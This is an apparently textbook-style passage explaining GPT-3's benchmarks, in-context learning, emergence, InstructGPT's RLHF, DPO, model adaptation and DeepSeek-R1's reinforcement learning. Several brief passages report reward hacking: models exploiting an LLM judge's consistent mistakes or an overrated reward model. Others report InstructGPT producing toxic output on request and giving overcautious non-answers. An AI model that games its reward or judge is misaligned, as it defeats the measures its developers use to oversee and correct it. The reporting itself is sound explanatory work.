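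Rogers and Luccioni compared scores on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE tests. GPT-3, with 32 examples per task in its prompt, scored 71.8, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 84.6. A fine-tuned BERT averaged 69.0, and the best system at the time averaged 89.0. Even the large version of RoBERTa has only 355 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3, so fine-tuning a small model still gave much better results than prompting a huge one if labelled examples were available. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to match the fine-tuned BERT, which had learned from 125,000.

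The average also hides large differences between tasks. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0 and BERT 70.6. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4, about what guessing would give, and BERT 69.6. GPT-3's developers tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt without success. They suggested that a model that reads only from left to right is at a disadvantage when it has to compare two passages, which is consistent with the experiments BERT's developers ran on reading in both directions.

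GPT-3 was already good at producing text that people accept as human. About 80 Americans per model judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time about GPT-3's, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Prompt wording and leaked test questions

A test score depends on the prompt as well as the model. In the table, GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one worked example than with none, but much better with several. The task is to supply exactly one missing word, which several examples make clear and the passage alone does not. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the score rose from 14.4 with no examples to 41.5 with several. The prompt did not teach the model those facts, so part of the gain must come from showing it what kind of answer the test expects.

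Other models share this sensitivity. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2022 evaluation of 30 models by Liang and colleagues, in which the prompt's layout and the number and choice of examples significantly affected every model. Reports of sensitivity to exact wording continued with GPT-4. Small differences between models tested with one prompt each are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Choosing the best prompt is also a problem, because testing many prompts on labelled data uses far more examples than the final prompt contains. Brown and colleagues chose the number of examples this way for some tests.

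Another problem is contamination, where test questions also appear in the training text. OpenAI tried to remove all overlaps before training, but a bug left many in, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. So the developers marked every test item that shared a run of words with the training data (usually 13 words for longer texts) and compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the unmarked items.

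On a quarter of the tests, more than half the items were marked, but most scores hardly changed when those items were excluded. Many of the overlaps were harmless. In DROP, a reading test, 93% of the items were marked because the training data contained the passages, but it did not contain the questions or answers. Other overlaps were a real concern. The training text contained 132 of the 273 problems in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-3's score fell from 88.6 to 86.2 on the unmarked items. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it fell from 82.3 to 79.3. The developers left out several tests based on Wikipedia because the training data contained nearly all of the tests' text.

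This comparison can exaggerate or hide the effect of memorisation if the marked items happen to be easier or harder than the rest. A small model with little room to memorise also did worse on the unmarked PIQA items, so they may be harder. Contamination has since become a standard objection to benchmark results. Rogers and Luccioni describe a public index with 375 entries for particular models and tests, and note that other researchers questioned GPT-4's reported place among the top 10% on a bar exam partly on these grounds.

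### How a network learns from its prompt

GPT-3's parameters do not change while it answers, so anything it learns from examples in the prompt must be in the vectors it computes for that prompt. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. For example, it would continue the sequence A B C A B with C (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

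The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A "previous-token head" in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for C records that C came after B. When B appears again, the induction head in the later layer computes a query for it that matches the keys of tokens that came after a B. C matches, so the head copies information from C and raises the probability that C comes next, although no parameter stores the fact that C follows B in this text.

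When researchers disabled induction heads in small models made only of attention layers, in-context learning got worse. The heads also form abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

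Copying from the prompt cannot explain how a model does a task such as removing symbols from a word when the answer is not in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) investigates another task that requires more than copying, in which every sum in the prompt is one too high. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the answer to "3+3=" that fits the pattern is 7. The proposed mechanism has the same two-step structure as an induction head, but the later heads pass on an operation, "add one", instead of a token.

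Another explanation is that the examples mostly help the model identify a task it already learned in pretraining. In this view, some heads combine the examples into a "function vector" that represents the task, and later layers carry out the task. Work from 2023 and 2024 found such heads in LLMs, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). The two explanations are compatible. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four separate circuits in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Some work like induction heads, while another turns the whole context into a representation of the task and predicts from it.

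Brown and colleagues left open how much GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt and how much it only recognises one from pretraining, and they expected the answer to vary by task. A few sentence pairs cannot teach French, so GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining. It more likely learns from the prompt how to unscramble words. Researchers have found circuits in small models that make both learning and recognition plausible, but nobody can fully explain how a model of GPT-3's size does either.

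### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The loss falls smoothly with size, but some of GPT-3's test scores jumped. The 13-billion-parameter version solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem. The 175-billion-parameter version solved all the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones and about 25% of the four-digit ones. It had not memorised many of the answers, because only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions occurred in its training text.

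In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent", meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not. In few-shot tests, an ability is emergent if models score no better than chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Ganguli and colleagues argued, also in 2022, that if such jumps cannot be predicted from smaller models, dangerous abilities could appear without warning too. Wei and colleagues noted, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that many abilities improve smoothly, some get worse with size, and others never rise above chance in any model.

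Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in size raises the chance of getting any one digit right by 20 percentage points, and that the digits are independent.

| Parameters | One digit correct | All five digits correct |
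|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 3% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 17% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 59% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If a model has a continuous score *Z* and a test records only whether *Z* is above a threshold *τ*, the test measures P(*Z* > *τ*), which can change sharply even when *Z* changes gradually.

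The jump is still real for someone who needs the sum, since an answer with four of its five digits correct is wrong. But a finer measure would have shown progress in the smaller models, which undermines the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming. GPT-3's sizes also exaggerate the effect. The two largest versions differ in size by a factor of 13, so an improvement spread over that range looks like a single step.

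Later work has supported parts of both positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claim of emergence should hold up under other metrics, other subsets of the test and other prompts, and ideally come with evidence of a new mechanism inside the model. Induction heads are such a mechanism, but they appear suddenly during training even in tiny models, so they do not show that a model has to reach a certain size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in small transformers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models are better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt, which would make many abilities appear to arrive at once. It also points out that some authors use "emergent" for anything a model can do without explicit training, whether or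 not there was a jump, a definition that covers most of what GPT-3 does.

The evidence does not support a single size at which many abilities emerge, so emergence does not give "large" a natural meaning. The size at which a score starts to rise sharply depends on the task, the metric and the prompt. It also depends on the amount of training text, as Chinchilla's results show.

### GPT-3 and the four questions

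GPT-3 is the first of the systems discussed so far to meet all four criteria. It generates text, and its 300 billion training tokens are 300 times the minimum that Rogers and Luccioni propose. It used the same parameters for every task in the tests, and a prompt was enough to specify each task, though not always to get a good result.

Google's 2007 phrase table drew on nearly seven times as much text as GPT-3 and held up to 300 billion counts, more than GPT-3 has parameters. But the table used only the last four tokens to choose the next one, and matched them exactly. GPT-3 uses up to 2,048 tokens and can apply what it learned from one wording to another, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect everything the model writes.

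GPT-3 treats an instruction as text to continue, and the most likely continuation is not always what the user wanted. When the developers gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. They solved this by putting three complete news articles before the sentence in the prompt.

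## InstructGPT: training a pretrained model to follow instructions

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after a second, much shorter round of training, in which OpenAI taught it to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, the model learns from example answers written by people. Then a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the model is trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI used the same method for the first ChatGPT later in 2022.

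### One prompt and two outputs

Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a young man's adventure in a distant era and one for a story about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine.

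GPT-3's output is a sensible continuation, because a writing assignment on a web page is often part of a list of assignments. It also continued a question about a piece of code, adding four multiple-choice options as if the question came from an exam. It answers that question about half the time, however. The researchers chose prompts that show the difference clearly, but did not choose among the outputs.

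A base model, such as GPT-3, has had only pretraining, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to carry out requests. A base model can often do the same tasks, but the user has to write a prompt whose likely continuation is the desired answer.

### Example answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and they wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because people rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

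The developers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, going through them 16 times with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. After the first pass, the loss on examples held back for testing began to rise, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

### A reward model fitted to human rankings

For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They removed its last layer, which gives token probabilities, and had the network give each answer a single number, the reward *r*. The difference between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

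$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Training lowers the average negative log probability of the contractors' actual choices. For a prompt *x* with *K* ranked answers, the loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair of answers, where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the contractor ranked higher and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other. Four answers make six pairs, and nine make 36.

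As an invented example, suppose a contractor ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Pair, preferred answer first | Difference in reward | Predicted probability of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
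| B and D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The average loss is 0.36. The pair of B and C adds the most to the loss because the model ranks them in the wrong order. Training has to raise B's reward relative to C's to reduce that part.

To test how well reward models generalise, the researchers trained some on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the contractors left out of training, compared with 72.4% for those included. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model could hardly have been much more accurate.

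### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last stage needs no human labels. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to one of 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, including the rankings, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model *π* maximises:

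$$E\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, E\left[\log \pi(x_{\text{pre}})\right]$$

Here *π*<sub>SFT</sub> is the model as it was after learning from the example answers. The *β* term penalizes moving away from it. Without this penalty, training could find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

If *γ* is 0, the best possible model has an exact formula:

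$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers. A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With *β* = 0.5, the best model gives A a probability of 0.65. With *β* = 0.1, it gives A a probability above 0.999. Training with a small *β* therefore relies heavily on the reward model.

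The penalty does not remove every bias. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was often too wordy. It blamed this partly on trainers who preferred longer answers and partly on optimizing too hard for the reward.

The term with *γ* continues ordinary pretraining on some of GPT-3's original data, *x*<sub>pre</sub>. The developers added it because reinforcement learning had lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, such as question answering and translation from French. The added term reversed most of these declines, although InstructGPT still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

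The final training run for the 175-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.6% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Fine-tuning on the example answers took about 0.1%.

### What the raters preferred in 2022

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when its prompts began with worked examples of following instructions, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

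Most of the raters were contractors who had produced the training data, and the prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with new raters and with prompts written for GPT-3. The results changed little.

The small model could win without having more knowledge than GPT-3, because raters judged how well an output served the request, and a base model often does not attempt the request at all. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, but the larger versions did better than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

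Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than quantity. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters ranked both of these models below the one fine-tuned only on the contractors' 13,000 prompts. Classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

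Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the raters or their instructions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories. The question contains a false assumption, and few training prompts did. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3.

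### Does an LLM have to follow instructions?

InstructGPT meets the same four criteria as GPT-3, but it is easier to direct with a prompt alone. A plain request is usually enough, while GPT-3 may need worked examples or carefully arranged text.

It seems more sensible to call a model an LLM if prompts can direct it at all, and to treat reliability as a matter of degree, than to reserve the term for models that follow instructions. The narrower definition, which some writers use, would include InstructGPT and exclude GPT-3, but most of InstructGPT's abilities came from pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method as one that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. InstructGPT could follow requests in French and answer questions about code, even though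 over 96% of its fine-tuning data was English and very little of it concerned code.

The 1.3-billion-parameter version is also an LLM if "large" refers to the amount of training text, because it learned from the same 300 billion tokens as the full GPT-3.

### How labs use preferences now

Labs still train base models and then adapt them to instructions. Mistral AI, for example, publishes its Ministral 3 models in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) compared them on Swedish journalism. The instruction-tuned version with 8 billion parameters wrote much better headlines than the base model, scoring 29.3 against 18.4 for overlap with the published headline. It was slightly worse at sorting articles by topic and clearly worse at picking out the main people, places and organisations.

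What has changed most is where the preference signal comes from and how developers train on it. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three methods that need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, follows from the formula for the best possible model. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

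The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the two-answer example, the best model raised A from 0.2 to 0.65 and lowered B from 0.8 to 0.35. With *β* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, and the difference is 1, as it should be. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model in the preference loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

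At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training needs only a file of ranked pairs, and the model does not have to generate new answers.

Of the other two methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not assume that an underlying reward explains people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than pairs of answers.

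Developers also use LLMs as judges in place of human raters, as Cohere did for part of North Small Translate's training. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that LLM judges favour style over factual accuracy, and that models learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes as training goes on. For mathematics and code, labs can instead use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones.

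Companies rarely publish the full recipe for their strongest models, so the exact mixture of these methods in a current chatbot is usually unknown.

### Seven ways to adapt a model

RLHF changes how a model behaves in general. Many users want something narrower, such as a model that knows a firm's products or writes in a regional dialect. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for this by where they store task information: in the model's weights (its parameters), in the prompt, or in vectors inserted while the model runs. The survey leaves out full fine-tuning because of its cost and does not cover document retrieval, but both fit the scheme.

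| Method | Where the new information goes | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | weights | there is plenty of raw text from a field or language, but few worked examples |
| Full fine-tuning | weights | there are many example answers and enough computing power to adjust every parameter |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | small additions to the weights | memory is limited, or one model has to serve many specialised tasks |
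| Preference optimisation | weights | people can compare answers more easily than they can write ideal ones |
| Task vectors | vectors inserted inside the model | the same narrow task recurs often and the developer can access the model's internals |
| Retrieved documents | prompt | facts change often or answers need sources |
| Instructions and examples | prompt | the task is new, changes often or has few examples |

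Developers can also combine these methods, for example by using low-rank updates for continued pretraining or preference optimisation and then adding retrieved documents when the model is used.

Prompting is the only one of the three types that works with models that companies offer only through an interface, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6. Anyone can read and edit a prompt, but results vary with its wording, as they did with GPT-3. Some developers therefore use another LLM to analyze the errors a prompt causes and revise it over many rounds. Long prompts are also expensive to run. Twenty examples of 100 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to every request, or 2 billion tokens over a million requests.

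Storing information in the weights adds little or nothing to each request, but it requires training. It also makes a shared server harder to run, because simultaneous requests for different tasks may need different additions to the weights.

Task vectors are the newest of the three types. In one version, a program runs the model on prompts with worked examples, records the internal vectors that represent the task, and adds them when the model later answers without examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, such methods store between about 100 and 130,000 numbers per task, while LoRA needs more than 3 million. They can perform as well as prompts with a few examples, but researchers have mostly tested them on simple tasks.

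In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. An editor can correct a document without retraining the model. Doll and colleagues cite studies in which retrieval made clinical answers more factual and raised the same model's accuracy on medical questions. However, if the search finds the wrong passage, the model may answer from it.

### How LoRA saves parameters

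LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a correction to each of its large matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The number *r* is called the rank, and *α* sets the size of the correction. With *d* = 3 and *r* = 1, *B* could be the column (1, 2, 3) and *A* the row (2, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3), so six numbers determine nine entries. But every row is a multiple of (2, 0, 1), which restricts the changes that training can make.

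The saving is much larger for real models. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each with 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. At rank 32, they have 262,144, or 1.6%. After training, a developer can add the correction to *W* and run the model at its original speed.

The restriction can also preserve what a model has already learned. Borggren and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 base model further on Swedish news, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. On journalism tasks, the score rose from 41.6 to 44.1 with full fine-tuning and to 44.5 with LoRA. On a general Swedish benchmark, it fell from 58.7 to 45.9 with full fine-tuning but only to 57.4 with LoRA.

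### Continued pretraining for Québec French

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token objective as the original pretraining, but only on text from the target field or language. In November 2026, two studies with the same main title tested when this helps. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) used LoRA with a rank of 32 to train each of nine base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French.

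In the main test, a model chooses the meaning of a regional expression from ten options. The table shows the macro-F1 of five of the models before and after training on formal text (literature, news and Wikipedia articles about Québec).

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion parameters | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 30.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33.7 | 35.2 |
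| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 39.1 | 36.9 |

The weakest model gained 8.2 points and almost caught up with the unadapted Llama model, which is six times its size. The two strongest models got worse. Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well a model already knows the dialect. The six models in between gained between 0.1 and 1.5 points in no clear order, so the evidence for a steady trend is weak. The LoRA settings also allow only small changes, and larger models might gain from more text or stronger training.

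The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Informal text alone, mostly from web forums, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models on regional expressions. For CroissantLLM, doubling a half-formal, half-informal mixture to 60 million tokens raised the score by only 0.1 points. Removing the literary works from the full mixture, while keeping the total at 30 million tokens, lowered its score by 5.4 points, but removing the Wikipedia articles made no difference. The literary works are old enough to be out of copyright and probably contain more traditional expressions than modern web text.

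Grammar scores hardly moved, but CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text. The test has only 178 yes-or-no questions, and a model can score that low by giving nearly always the same answer, so the drop may not mean that CroissantLLM understood less. When standard French replaced half of a mixed training set, the reading score recovered from 40.8 to 50.1 without any loss on regional expressions, but the score for judging film reviews fell from 50.8 to 43.1.

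Perplexity was misleading here. CroissantLLM had its best perplexity on Québec French when trained without the literary works, but that mixture also gave its worst result on expressions among the five that each left out one kind of text. Khan and colleagues attribute the better perplexity to easier test text, since literature has a more varied vocabulary.

### Continued pretraining for clinical German

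Doll and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text, over 300 times as much text as in the Québec study. Ordinary continued pretraining can erase a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers merged each trained model with its original version by interpolating between the two sets of parameters. Continued pretraining lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on school mathematics from 71.2 to 57.9, and merging raised it to 72.2.

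The researchers saved 18 versions of each model during training. They tested each version's knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. To assess the quality of longer answers, they used GPT-5-mini to compare each version's responses to 216 medical prompts with the original model's responses.

The two measures improved at different speeds. GPT-5-mini's preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the medical questions took 3.5 billion. The judge's separate ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings for factual accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore sound like a doctor before it has learned much more medicine. The evidence for this gap in speed is tentative, because usable estimates for both measures were available for only six models and the difference was not statistically significant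 (*p* = 0.06).

Adaptation also made smaller models more competitive with larger general ones. After adaptation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's preference score against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter version rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. On HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher after adaptation than before. No medical experts checked the answers, and most of the test material was machine-translated.

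The Swedish news study found a similar split between kinds of task. Continued pretraining on news alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model's average journalism score from 39.7 to 37.0. Mixing in code, English and general Swedish text raised it to 41.5. With that mixture and LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter model got better at writing headlines and summaries, and its score on a general-knowledge quiz rose from 60.1 to 71.4, but it got slightly worse at sorting articles by topic.

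Borggren and colleagues then restored instruction-following without further training. They subtracted the base model's parameters from those of Mistral's instruction-tuned version and added the difference to their own model. This raised the LoRA model's average score on journalism tasks from 44.5 to 46.0, compared with 43.4 for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. The same step lowered the fully fine-tuned model's average from 44.1 to 38.6, possibly because full fine-tuning changes the parameters more. In the 3-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning had moved the parameters more than twice as far from the base model's as LoRA had.

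## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning and work with tools

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model of similar strength and published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from a pretrained model, gave it problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded it for getting them right.

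InstructGPT also learned from rewards, but these came from a network that imitated human raters. Guo and colleagues avoided such networks for reasoning problems because a model in a long training run tends to find answers that the network overrates.

### A reward for correct answers

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It had pretrained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. To make the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without any example answers written by people. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

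The problems came in four kinds:

| Kind of problem | Number | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | compares the final number or formula with the known answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | runs the code on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | compares the chosen option with the correct one |
| Logic | 15,000 | compares the final option or number with the known answer |

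The developers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether one was correct.

In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and there was a further reward for using the markers properly. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with those of the other answers to the same question:

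$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the markers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

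PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This is hard when the model may later contradict what it wrote first. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this prediction. It still penalizes moving away from a reference model, but the developers replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from the base model. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

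### Longer answers and better scores

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. When the developers drew 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and answer lengths and scores both jumped.

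One of the problems shows why checking pays. It asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \quad a > 1$$

Squaring twice removes the roots and leaves *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + *a*² − *a* = 0. For *a* = 3 this equation has four real solutions, about −2, −1.30, 1 and 2.30, which add up to 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions, and only *x* = 1 satisfies the original equation, so the correct sum is 1. A model earns the reward for this problem if it tests its solutions, but not if it stops after the algebra. Partway through training, R1-Zero interrupted its algebra on this problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again from the original equation. At about this stage, "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its answers.

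Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and credit reinforcement learning with it, but pretraining deserves part of the credit. The base model's training data included many worked solutions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning probably took behavior that the base model already showed occasionally and made it common.

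### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at following instructions. To fix this, the developers took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a more conversational style. Another model rewrote the rest in that style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand of these examples produced an intermediate model, Dev1. The developers then applied more reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language, and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary requests. A last round of reinforcement learning used a reward model for general requests, but only in its final 400 steps, because using it for longer led the model being trained to exploit it.

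| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, quality of replies to users | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

The rewritten examples lowered Dev1's AIME score by about 19 points, but later training recovered the loss. The finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Making the reasoning readable seems to have made it slightly less effective.

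R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, partly because its developers chose this style, which users find more engaging. R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The developers warn that the style may win unwarranted trust, and that it mainly reflects their own engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

### Beyond predicting the next word of a corpus

People often describe an LLM as a program that predicts the likeliest next word from the text it has read. For GPT-3's training this is nearly right, because the loss depends only on the tokens that actually came next in the corpus. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning has no such token to compare with. The model writes a whole answer, a program checks how it ends, and the resulting number changes the probability of everything the model wrote on the way. Apart from the reward for format, training on a question *q* raises this quantity:

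$$E_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,] = P(\text{the answer is correct} \mid q)$$

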